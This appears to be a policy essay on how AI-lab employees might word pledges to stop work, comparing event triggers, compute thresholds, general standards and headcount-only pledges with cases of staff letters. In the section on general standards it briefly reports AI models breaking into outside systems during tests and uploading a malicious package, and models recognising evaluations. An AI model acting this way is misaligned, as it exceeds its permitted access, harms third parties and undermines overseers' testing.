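The exceptions are fairly narrow. The company's AI may help shoot down missiles already in flight, but not attack the launchers. It may also do logistics, research without live targets, and intelligence analysis that "supports but does not replace" human targeting decisions. The intelligence exception is the easiest to stretch, since a ranked list of targets could count as support.

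Neither Standard is an event that anyone can check. To decide whether human control is appropriate, reviewers would consider the number of recommendations per person, the time for each decision and the quality of the information, but Turner deliberately sets no fixed limits. Only the procedure around these judgements can be checked.

A seven-person body appointed by the chief scientist reviews risky contracts before the company signs. At least four members come from AI research and two from teams that work on defence or public-sector deals. The full text allows ten business days for a review and a possible extension of ten more, so a review could take four weeks, though Turner describes the delay as capped at ten days. The review period starts only when the body confirms that it has all the documents. If the body neither objects nor extends the review in time, the contract can go ahead.

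The body can't block a contract. If it finds a breach, the chief scientist or chief executive can proceed after giving a written explanation. But another passage gives them 30 days to provide that explanation, a drafting gap that could let a company in a hurry claim the right to sign first. AI staff receive a yearly report of how many times leaders overrode the body, but it doesn't include the findings.

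An override is a much better trigger than the Standard behind it. Signatories would only have to decide whether the chief executive went ahead after the body found a breach, not what human control means. They might not learn of an override from the yearly report until many months later, but Turner includes a faster route. Any employee assigned to a project can ask for its status and must get an answer within ten business days. If the answer is that leaders overrode a finding, the company can't require that person to keep working on the project, which is close to a one-person pledge that the employer has agreed to in advance.

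Turner also saw that a company can ruin a review body without abolishing it. Cutting the budget, leaving a vacancy open for more than 30 days and restricting access to contracts all count as changes that require 30 days' notice to staff. Signatories who want to protect a safety board could copy this list into their pledge.

The design depends heavily on the chief scientist, and Turner wrote it with Dean in mind. If the chief scientist leaves, the body's chair takes over the role, and Google would have needed that clause by August. But Google never adopted the framework, and Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused its terms. Turner hoped Google would then walk away.

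### Why self-improvement resists a checkable line

AI self-improvement, unlike the signing of a contract, doesn't happen at a definite moment. AI already writes much of the code at leading labs and helps to design chips, test models and produce training data. If a pledge's trigger is AI helping to build its successor, the trigger is already met on the day people sign. If the trigger is AI doing everything alone, it may never be met, because the lab can keep one person to approve whatever the system proposes.

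Signatories could pick a number in between, such as AI writing 95% of the lab's code. They could count this, but it doesn't measure how much control people have over the lab. A lab where AI writes nearly all the code but people choose every experiment may be under better control than one where AI writes half the code and also chooses the experiments.

The speed of research is closer to what people fear. Anthropic's current threshold uses this measure: two years of earlier progress in one. But nobody can observe how fast a lab would have moved without AI, and a lab that doubles its progress may have done so by buying more chips. Two honest researchers could look at the same year and disagree about whether the lab had crossed the threshold.

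A fixed test of long research tasks would give a clearer answer if the pledge names the test and the score. But it would measure only what a model can do, and a lab could still be cautious in how it uses a model that reaches the score.

Permissions may be the best place to look for an event:

> We will stop work if the lab allows an AI system to start a training run without approval from a named employee.

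Somebody has to grant that permission, so it has a date. The remaining weakness is that the reviewer may approve experiments without examining them, the same problem Turner faced with targeting. A person who approves 240 AI-proposed experiments in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. A pledge could set a minimum time or a maximum number of approvals, but a reviewer could meet either limit and still approve everything without scrutiny. The wording also doesn't cover people who set out to automate research openly and with full approval, as Dean's new company does.

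### What a training-compute line catches and misses

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, comes much closer to a clean line. A common estimate for today's language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) active for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in the training data. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is under a line at 10²⁶, and doubling both numbers would put it well over.

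The main attraction is that staff can object before the model exists, because labs plan large runs in advance. Staff also don't have to agree about what the model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ calculations needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵, so a lab can build it while staying well below a 10²⁶ threshold. A lab can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or get more out of a finished model by running many copies for longer. Running more copies matters for self-improvement because it could let a lab automate a great deal of research without another large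 training run.

The line can also produce false triggers. A huge run might yield a disappointing model, or one with excellent safeguards, and signatories would still have to stop work. Those who oppose all larger models want this, but colleagues who only want better safeguards won't sign.

The pledge also needs rules for counting training compute. If a lab trains an old model further, the new run may look small unless the total includes the original training. California's 2025 frontier AI law adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total, and signatories could copy that rule.

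For people who want safeguards and not a ban, compute works better as a way to set a deadline:

> We will stop work if the lab starts a training run above 10²⁶ calculations before publishing a safety case for that run.

This gives the lab a way to continue and doesn't affect harmless small projects, but it still doesn't distinguish good safety cases from bad ones.

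## Third view: state a general standard and rely on judgement

Supporters of a general standard would base the whole pledge on the kind of judgement needed to assess a safety case. Signatories would promise to stop work if, for example, the lab became "reckless" or trained a model "without adequate safeguards". They or an adjudicator would decide later whether it had done so.

The best reason to write a pledge this way is that nobody can list in advance the conduct that will matter. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a setup mistake had left the tests connected to the open internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the package ended up on 15 outside systems. Signatories might have thought of a trigger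 for deliberately letting a hacking model onto the internet, but that trigger wouldn't have covered a mistake. If they had promised to stop work when the lab tests dangerous models "without adequate containment", they would at least have had to consider whether the containment was adequate.

Dangers also build up gradually. A lab might cut a day from its safety tests at each release and let its models run unsupervised for slightly longer each month. No single step would justify a walkout, so anyone writing a list of events would have to pick one arbitrarily as the trigger. Someone applying a general standard can consider the whole year's changes together.

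The choice of trigger also affects whether people keep their pledges. Suppose the trigger is a missing risk report, and on the day the report is only a week late and the model seems harmless. A signatory would be giving up her job over something she doesn't think is very wrong, so she'll look for a reason not to. Under a general standard, she would act only after concluding that her employer is endangering people, and someone who believes that is more likely to follow through. But that conclusion would commit her to giving up her job, and if her shares are about to vest, she has a strong reason to decide that things aren't quite that bad. The temptation to back out remains, but it comes before the trigger fires, when nobody else can see it.

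### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon acted on a judgement like this when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and it cost him money. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He posted that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there vested, though he still has shares in OpenAI.

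There is no public sign that Coxon had named a line beforehand. According to Axios, he reached his breaking point because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win the race remained strong. He said it is now "just a daily fact" of the work that models notice they are in a test. None of this happened on a particular date, so a list of events probably wouldn't have covered what made him leave.

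Coxon's case also shows how much a general standard leaves undecided. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, yet he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Gonzales reports that Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. These statements are consistent if his complaint is about the race itself and what it may push Anthropic to do later. But an adjudicator deciding whether Anthropic was "reckless" could quote him in support of either answer.

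Some of his colleagues agreed with much of what he wrote but stayed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both could reasonably think that they do more good inside the lab than outside it. So people who sincerely share a diagnosis can still disagree about whether it's a reason to leave, and a pledge that only says "reckless" doesn't help them agree on when to act.

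Coxon had announced no condition, so Anthropic's managers also couldn't have kept him by meeting one. A few days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Amodei had just published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting training. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "changed nothing". paddo was writing less than a week after the resignation, which is early to judge, but a lab can easily agree with a general warning and carry on.

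### Stay-or-leave statements

Coxon reached his decision in his own time. In the summer of 2026, the blogger lovkush suggested making lab researchers face the decision regularly. Every six months, each would publicly state that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of working at their lab and had decided to stay or leave.

The idea came out of a party conversation with an Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable. lovkush first proposed that researchers publish personal red lines, meaning the things that would make them quit. The researcher replied that this would probably become a "checkbox exercise", with people pasting in a standard statement that had no consequences. The six-monthly statement was a response to that objection. lovkush describes this memory as "extremely shaky", so it's poor evidence of what Anthropic staff think, but the objection is reasonable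 whoever made it.

People could paste in the new statement as well. lovkush accepts this, but suspects that most people wouldn't say they had reflected unless they had, whereas someone might honestly post generic red lines and later change their mind. This is only partly convincing, because although lying about having reflected is uncomfortable, the reflection can be very short, and "I have decided to stay" might become routine by the third or fourth round. The two also discussed replacing the statement with a private conversation every six months, which the researcher thought would feel like an inquisition. lovkush still wanted red lines too, and argued that lab employees who worry about catastrophe are obliged to publish them regularly.

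The statement sets a date for the decision, which a standard alone doesn't do. If no date is set, an employee can stay for years without ever choosing to. But the statement sets no threshold at which an employee must leave, so nobody can break their word by deciding to stay.

This practice would be more demanding if each researcher also wrote down what would have changed their answer. Colleagues could compare this with what the same person wrote six months earlier and notice if they kept changing their threshold. These written conditions would again be a red line, but the researcher would have to review them twice a year.

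### Hassabis and Turner on what a principle is

The main objection to this view is that a standard binds nobody if people weigh the benefits and harms only when a decision arises. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind after campaigning against its parent company's Pentagon contract, makes this objection to Demis Hassabis's account of Google's AI Principles.

The 2018 version of the Principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. Turner says this led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. The 2025 version removed the list. When an interviewer later asked Hassabis whether he had compromised by letting militaries buy DeepMind's technology, he said he hadn't. He argued that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic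 values would win. He said the fundamental point of the Principles had always been that the benefits must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm", which he considered a high bar. Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

Turner answers, "That's not a principle." In Turner's view, people bind themselves to a principle beforehand so that they can't reason their way out of it once breaking it starts to look worthwhile.

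Hassabis came to his position after trying and failing to negotiate a separate legal structure for DeepMind. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him and DeepMind, he explains that he had wanted a safety arrangement with Google that didn't depend on trust. He came to think that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that people who draw bright lines years ahead will "probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He decided it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and take part in the discussion when a safety issue came up.

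He has a point about the lines, since the 2018 weapons pledge covered only fully autonomous weapons and missed many of the targeting tools that companies later built. Case-by-case review can also lead to a refusal, as it apparently did when Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest.

Turner replies that a person with a say in the company's decisions faces the same crisis as a board would, but with shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and no duty to explain the decision to anyone. Turner also asks how Google can weigh the harms of a contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful purpose without telling the company what those purposes are. The second argument is stronger because even someone with perfect motives needs enough information to apply a standard well.

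Turner and Hassabis both rely on judgement, but they differ on what should be judged. Turner's proposal to Google would have reviewers decide whether human control over an attack is "appropriate", which takes considerable judgement but limits the question to human control. Under Hassabis's test, a large enough benefit can justify any harm that the law allows, and defending democracy is a very large benefit. A standard based only on how dangerous something is would not let benefits justify harm.

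### How US labour law treats a fear of danger

A similar problem arises in US labour law when workers stop work over a danger that their employer denies. The two protections described here probably wouldn't cover a pledged walkout over AI, because they concern danger to workers at their own workplace, whereas signatories mostly fear what a model could do to everyone else. But signatories can borrow the form of the test.

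Under Section 502, which Congress added in 1947 and lawyers often cite as part of the National Labor Relations Act, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" don't count as being on strike. If their union has agreed not to strike, they haven't broken that agreement.

In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a union relying on section 502 to justify breaking a no-strike promise needs "ascertainable, objective evidence" that an abnormal danger exists. Miners in Pennsylvania had walked out when the company brought back two foremen accused of falsifying records of the mine's airflow. Poor airflow can let explosive gas build up. The company had already repaired the ventilation, but the miners feared working under people they couldn't trust to report the next problem. An appeals court had held that an honest belief in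 the danger was enough, however unjustified, and the Supreme Court rejected that test.

The miners' fear closely resembles that of many AI safety staff, who often worry less about a particular model than about whether the people checking it are careful and honest. This kind of fear is also hard to prove justified, because a false record is good evidence that someone failed to do a check properly but much weaker evidence that the workplace is dangerous today.

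*Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980) concerned a more immediate danger. At a factory in Ohio, a wire screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch falling parts, and maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto it. One fell through and died. Less than two weeks later, two others refused an order to work on part of the old screen. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

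The Supreme Court upheld a Labor Department regulation that protects employees who refuse dangerous work, provided they act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position would have to conclude that there was a real danger of death or serious injury, and that the usual official channels were too slow to remove it. Where possible, the employee must also have asked the employer to fix the problem first. An employee whose refusal turns out to be unreasonable can still lose their job, so the employee carries the risk of a false trigger.

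### A trigger in the same form

A pledge could combine these tests:

> We will stop work if we honestly believe that the lab's conduct has made a mass-casualty disaster clearly more likely than when we signed. We must first give the adjudicator evidence that would lead a reasonable AI researcher to the same belief, and ask the lab in writing to correct the problem. If the lab corrects it, we will keep working.

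The comparison with the day of signing serves the same purpose as "abnormally" in section 502. Mining is dangerous on an ordinary day, and by Hubinger's estimate so is building AI. If the trigger were simply "a serious risk of catastrophe", some signatories would think it had already been met when they signed. Because the starting point is fixed, small changes also add up, so the lab can't avoid the trigger by relaxing its precautions slowly.

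The draft leaves out *Whirlpool*'s urgency requirement. A worker can wait until the danger is immediate and then refuse to step onto a weak screen, but AI staff who wait that long may be too late to prevent the harm.

Coxon was sincere, but he might not have met this test. He could have cited the break-ins and models that recognise when they are being tested as evidence that the danger was growing. But the trigger also requires that the lab's conduct increased the danger, and the lab could have quoted his own statement that he hadn't seen it compromise safety. That would be a missed trigger if he was right that joining the race is itself the dangerous conduct. Signatories who agree with him should say so in the pledge, but they would then have to explain why they still work at the lab on the day they sign.

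The draft does help with the disagreement between Coxon and the colleagues who stayed. They differed less about the danger than about what to do. Signatories to a pledge decide in advance what to do, so when the time came they would have to agree only about the danger.

Even that may be difficult. An inspector can measure the airflow in a mine, but reasonable AI researchers can look at the same test results and reach very different estimates of the risk. A lot then depends on whether the draft says the evidence "would" or "could" lead a reasonable researcher to believe in the danger. Under "would", a few respected sceptics may be enough to stop the trigger from firing, while under "could", a few respected pessimists may be enough to set it off.

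## Fourth view: set no conduct trigger in advance

Arguments over words like "would" and "could" arise because the pledge depends on what the lab has done. On the fourth view, staff avoid these arguments by making no pledge that depends on the lab's conduct. They can promise to act once enough colleagues have promised the same, or they can promise nothing, wait until the lab does something they object to, and then issue a demand.

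### The headcount-only pledge

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, makes a participation threshold the pledge's only condition. Each signatory would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months once at least N employees at every frontier lab had signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests counting seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

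Signatories could walk away without resigning, either by taking a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or by coming to work and refusing everything except safety projects. A secure website would check where they work and keep their names confidential until the threshold was met. It would also publish a running total for each lab, without naming the lab, so that people could see the stoppage coming and plan for it.

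Setting no conduct trigger suits researchers who worry about the race as a whole. Their lab may keep every promise it has made and still be racing, which was roughly Jacob Coxon's complaint about Anthropic, so a trigger based on misconduct may never fire. The author suspects that many of these researchers stay at work because they feel they can't change anything alone. A pledge triggered by headcount addresses that feeling directly. It also partly answers Anthropic's argument against slowing down alone, because staff at the other labs would stop at the same time. Nobody has to rule on anyone's conduct, and the stoppage can end on a fixed date.

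The author thinks the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. A public count of people willing to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence of concern than another open letter. If hardly anyone signed, governments would learn that they can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. The argument from low turnout is the weaker of the two, since people might refuse to sign because of their visas or distrust of the website.

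Signatories still have to use judgement, but about the action rather than the trigger. They have to decide whether testing a new model, or making it cheaper to run, counts as "model advancement". Someone also has to verify the signatures without alerting employers, and the author knew of no risk-free way to confirm a work email address.

The bigger difficulty is needing N people at every lab. If *n*₁ to *n*₇ are the numbers of signatories at the seven labs, the pledge takes effect only when

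min(*n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*₇) ≥ *N*

Suppose N is 100, six labs have 500 signatories each, and the seventh has 99. Then 3,099 people have signed, but none of them stops work. Leaving out the reluctant labs would make the threshold easier to reach, but the stoppage would achieve less. One reader of the proposal estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join. Employees in China might face government scrutiny for signing.

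### Waiting for an event

The best argument for waiting is that staff then know what they are objecting to. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, employees could have demanded that the company stop such tests until an outsider had checked their isolation, without having to agree on any other danger. A lab can also learn from a demand how to end the dispute, which it can't learn from a trigger alone.

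Staff at technology companies have made many demands of this kind. None of the cases below was a pledge tied to a lab's conduct, but they give some idea of what works.

| Case | What staff wanted | Threat and deadline | Who could check the result | Support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | Google cancels a Pentagon contract and adopts a policy against warfare technology | None | Anyone, once Google announced it | Thousands | Google let the contract lapse in 2019 |
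| Amazon climate walkout, 2019 | Zero emissions by 2030, and two other demands | A walkout on a fixed date, whatever Amazon did | Anyone for the promises, mainly Amazon for the emissions | More than 1,000 | Amazon promised net-zero emissions by 2040 |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board resigns and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman return | Resignation, "imminently" | Anyone | 747 of 770 staff | Altman returned within days |
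| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI refuse two military uses of AI | None | Only people who could read the contracts | About 1,100 | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | Google refuses all classified military work | None | Anyone, once a deal became public | More than 600 | Google signed |
| DeepMind union drive, from May 2026 | Union recognition, a weapons ban, an ethics body and a right to refuse projects | A legal process after 10 working days, and talk of research strikes with no date | Anyone for recognition, mainly staff for the rest | 98% in a vote of union members | Google refused voluntary recognition, and a staff ballot is due |
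| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government supports tools for slowing AI | None | Anyone, if the government announced it | 1,224 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

### Google in 2018 and Amazon in 2019

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The Google staff who opposed it made no threats in their letter, but several resigned. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, credits the petition and the resignations with forcing Google to abandon the contract. Google also adopted the weapons ban that it dropped in 2025. Lovely points out that Palantir took over the Maven work, so the Pentagon still got it.

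A staff group at Amazon wanted the company to reach zero emissions by 2030, end cloud contracts that help oil companies extract more oil, and stop funding politicians or lobbyists who deny climate change. More than a thousand employees promised to walk out on 20 September 2019, the day of a global climate strike. Amazon announced its 2040 target the day before, and the staff walked out anyway.

The organisers had never offered to call off the walkout if Amazon agreed to their demands, so Amazon couldn't have prevented it by agreeing. The prospect of bad publicity still gave the company a reason to announce something before the walkout. Amazon had probably started preparing its plan before the organisers started collecting names, so the walkout may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the content of the plan.

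### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A letter to the board began circulating among staff on Monday. By that evening, 747 of the 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* quotes the signers as writing that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary run by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had left in protest. They would do this "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and both men returned.

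This condition was easy to check because it concerned only who held which jobs. Anyone could learn from the news whether Altman was chief executive again. It was much harder to establish whether he had been honest with the board, and an outside investigation into his conduct didn't finish until March 2024. The staff could enforce their demand without settling that question.

Although "imminently" set no date, nobody could wait long. Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman that Monday, and each day in their new jobs would have made a return harder. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the sale was due to end at the beginning of December, that no money had been sent yet, and that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. The board also couldn't have run the company if nearly all its staff had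 left.

The board still held out after the 747 signatures, and the two sides reached a deal only late on Tuesday. The deal didn't match the letter, because Adam D'Angelo, an existing director, kept his seat and Altman and Brockman didn't get theirs back. An adjudicator who read the letter literally would have found that the board hadn't met the letter's terms, but the staff accepted the result and stayed. People who issue a demand can decide for themselves that an offer is close enough, whereas signatories to a pledge may have to follow a text they wrote years earlier.

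This episode is the most successful staff ultimatum at an AI lab so far, but it's weak evidence about safety pledges, partly because the signers had other jobs to go to. Microsoft had assured them that it had positions for everyone. Fortune (2023) also reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned and to hire staff on visas. People who stop work to slow AI down can't expect rival AI companies to be so welcoming.

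The staff also stood to lose money if Altman stayed away. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* reports that one of them admitted to Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that millions of dollars in equity were at stake. In a safety walkout, signatories would usually have a financial reason to stay, because leaving would put their shares at risk.

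OpenAI's investors also wanted Altman back. Microsoft, the largest investor, signalled that it wouldn't oppose his return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Employees who stop work over safety would more likely face united opposition from managers and investors.

The 97% signing rate may overstate how many staff were ready to leave. Wccftech, also drawing on Business Insider, reports that most employees didn't want to work for Microsoft and that some felt pressure to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff". The threat worked anyway, perhaps because Microsoft's job offer made it believable.

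Even the number of signers was hard to confirm from outside. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but couldn't verify that every signature came from an employee. This mattered little because almost everyone had signed, but in a headcount-only pledge, one false signature could start a walkout.

### Two letters about Pentagon contracts

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported just over 200 signatures on the first Thursday evening. The total later reached nearly 1,000 at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI.

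The signers argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this worked only while nobody knew where the others stood. The letter therefore served one purpose of a headcount-only pledge, which is to show people how many others agree with them, but it didn't commit signers to any action. The organisers verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous.

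The demand was also fairly loose. The signers hoped their leaders would "continue to refuse" permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. A company could sign a contract and say it had still refused both, as OpenAI soon did. More than 100 Google AI staff asked for similar limits in a separate letter to Jeff Dean.

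The April letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more exact. Its signers wanted him to refuse to make Google's AI available for any classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They reasoned that Google can't monitor how anyone uses its models on isolated military networks, so "trust us" would be the only protection, as The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* puts it. Any classified contract would break a blanket refusal, so nobody would have to argue about what "appropriate human oversight" means in a contract clause.

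AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, so Google couldn't dismiss them as a few junior engineers. But they threatened nothing, and they were late. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* mentions a media report that Google had already reached an agreement. Alex Turner's separate efforts inside the company didn't stop the deal either.

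Three months later, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections to Pichai. It had about seven times as many signers as the April letter, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the April letter came mostly from people close to AI, but they suggest that organisers will find it harder to reach a high participation threshold over military contracts than over jobs.

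### The DeepMind union drive

In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted to seek recognition. They wanted Google to create an independent ethics body, let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, and restore its commitment not to build AI for weapons. In a letter, they gave management 10 working days to recognise the union or agree to mediated talks.

That deadline applied only to recognition, and the stated consequence of missing it was a legal process. The demand about weapons had no deadline. Google declined on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this opened a 20-working-day window, after which the unions could ask a government committee to compel recognition. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition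 Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union said it expected a formal ballot of staff "in the coming months". The ballot hadn't taken place by 1 December.

Winning the ballot may not settle the weapons demand. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind holds that employees may negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company takes. Publicity has already had some effect. After Sofia Liguori resigned and published her employment terms, DeepMind began looking at changing a clause that bars researchers for life from criticising the company.

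Union supporters have also talked about research strikes. According to Lovely, staff would avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly, but keep making smaller updates so that managers wouldn't notice. This would protect the strikers, but a strike that managers can't detect puts little immediate pressure on them. Strikers also couldn't tell whether their colleagues were taking part, which is the main assurance a headcount is supposed to provide. Liguori said in December that she wasn't claiming a strike was close.

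### "Pacing the Frontier"

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 attracted far more senior people, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they didn't ask any company to slow down now. They set no condition on their own work, so nothing a lab did later could oblige them to act.

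That restraint helps explain the number of signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that the time for one had come. He also reproduces a count of signers by company: 546 at Anthropic (about 9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (about 1.9%). Employees of xAI were conspicuously missing.

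These figures are discouraging for the headcount-only pledge. Signers gave up nothing, and two of the employers had endorsed the statement, yet a threshold of 200 people at every lab would have failed at Google by one signature and at xAI by far more. People would presumably be slower to sign a pledge that might cost them months of pay.

### Threats and precise demands

The OpenAI letter is the only one of the seven cases in which staff threatened to leave and also told their employer how to prevent it. They got most of what they wanted within two days. The April letter to Pichai contained an equally clear demand but no threat, and Google went ahead. The February letter made no threat, and the companies could reinterpret its demand. The Maven letter shows that a written threat isn't always necessary, though the resignations gave Google a reason to expect more of them.

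Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of a threat from the other differences between them. OpenAI's staff were nearly unanimous and had investors on their side. Google's staff had lost bargaining power since 2018, and current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs had weakened it. Even a clear threat in April might have failed, because 600 people are a small part of Google's workforce.

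### Organising after the decision

Waiting also means that the lab faces no stated consequence when it makes its decision. Let *B* be what the lab gains from a decision, *C* what a walkout would cost it, and *q* the probability it assigns to a walkout if it goes ahead. A threat known in advance should deter the lab if *q* × *C* is greater than *B*. Once the lab has signed a contract, backing out has its own cost, *S*, so the threat has to satisfy

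*q* × *C* > *B* + *S*

Suppose a contract is worth $100 million, cancelling it would cost another $50 million, and a walkout would cost $400 million. The lab should decline the contract if it thinks a walkout is more than 25% likely, but once it has signed, it should cancel only if it thinks the likelihood is above 37.5%.

A lab can guess that its staff might protest, as Google could after Maven, but managers who have seen two letters pass without consequence will probably think the risk is low. Organisers also have to write a text and find signers while the company is finishing the deal, and they may lose their jobs for it. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, according to Lovely.

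The headcount-only pledge avoids this late start, but it gives the lab no reason to behave better. A lab that delays a release to finish its safety tests loses its staff on the same day as one that skips them. A lab can try to prevent the stoppage only by discouraging people from signing. People who oppose the whole race may accept that, but those who mainly want better safeguards have little reason to sign.

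A possible compromise is to recruit people in advance and choose the demand later, much as a union does. Members could agree that they will all stop work if, say, two-thirds of them vote for it. The lab would then know that its staff could act quickly, but not what would lead them to act. At Google in April, such a group could have voted as soon as the contract talks became known, but its members would still have had to decide whether a classified contract justified a walkout.

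## How precise the wording should be

Supporters of an event list and supporters of a general standard disagree about when to decide what counts as a breach. An event list settles this before anyone signs, while a word like "reckless" leaves it open until something has happened. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, needs only facts to apply, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", requires someone to judge afterwards what was reasonable. A pledge that borrows a lab's safety framework mixes rules and standards, and a headcount-only pledge avoids the problem.

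### The economics of rules and standards

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, weighed the advantages and disadvantages of making laws precise. People can predict how a precise law will apply to them, and courts can apply it quickly. But it takes more effort to write, and more negotiation when many people have to approve the text. It also prohibits some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct.

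Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asked when people work out what a law requires. With a rule, lawmakers do this once, in advance. With a standard, everyone who wants to obey the law has to do it, and so does every court that applies it. So the more often people will have to apply a law, the stronger the case for a rule. If a rule takes *D* more hours to draft than a standard and saves *a* hours each time someone applies it, it is worth the trouble after *n* applications when

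*n* × *a* > *D*

Kaplow's result favours a rule when signatories apply the trigger themselves, and much less so when they leave it to an adjudicator, because *n* includes every time someone consults the text to decide what to do. Suppose a rule takes 300 more hours to draft than a standard. If 100 signatories check the text against four releases a year, and a rule saves each of them an hour per release, it saves 400 hours in the first year. If only an adjudicator applies the text, the trigger may fire once or never, and saving 40 hours of argument once would not justify the extra drafting.

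But a few hundred hours matter little compared with a hundred lost jobs, so another of Kaplow's points is probably more important. People are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. Managers who can't tell what a pledge forbids can't avoid doing it, even if they want to.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed the wording is, so a long, detailed text can still be a standard rather than a rule. Alex Turner's draft for military contracts is long and detailed, but reviewers would still have to decide what "appropriate" human control means.

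Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, apply similar reasoning to contracts. Two companies can put their effort into the drafting or save it for a later dispute. They might specify a widget that weighs ten pounds, so that a court only has to settle what it weighed. If they instead ask for a widget "of merchantable quality", the court must also decide which facts show good quality. Vague wording costs more to litigate, but the companies pay that cost only if they end up in court, and the court has the benefit of hindsight.

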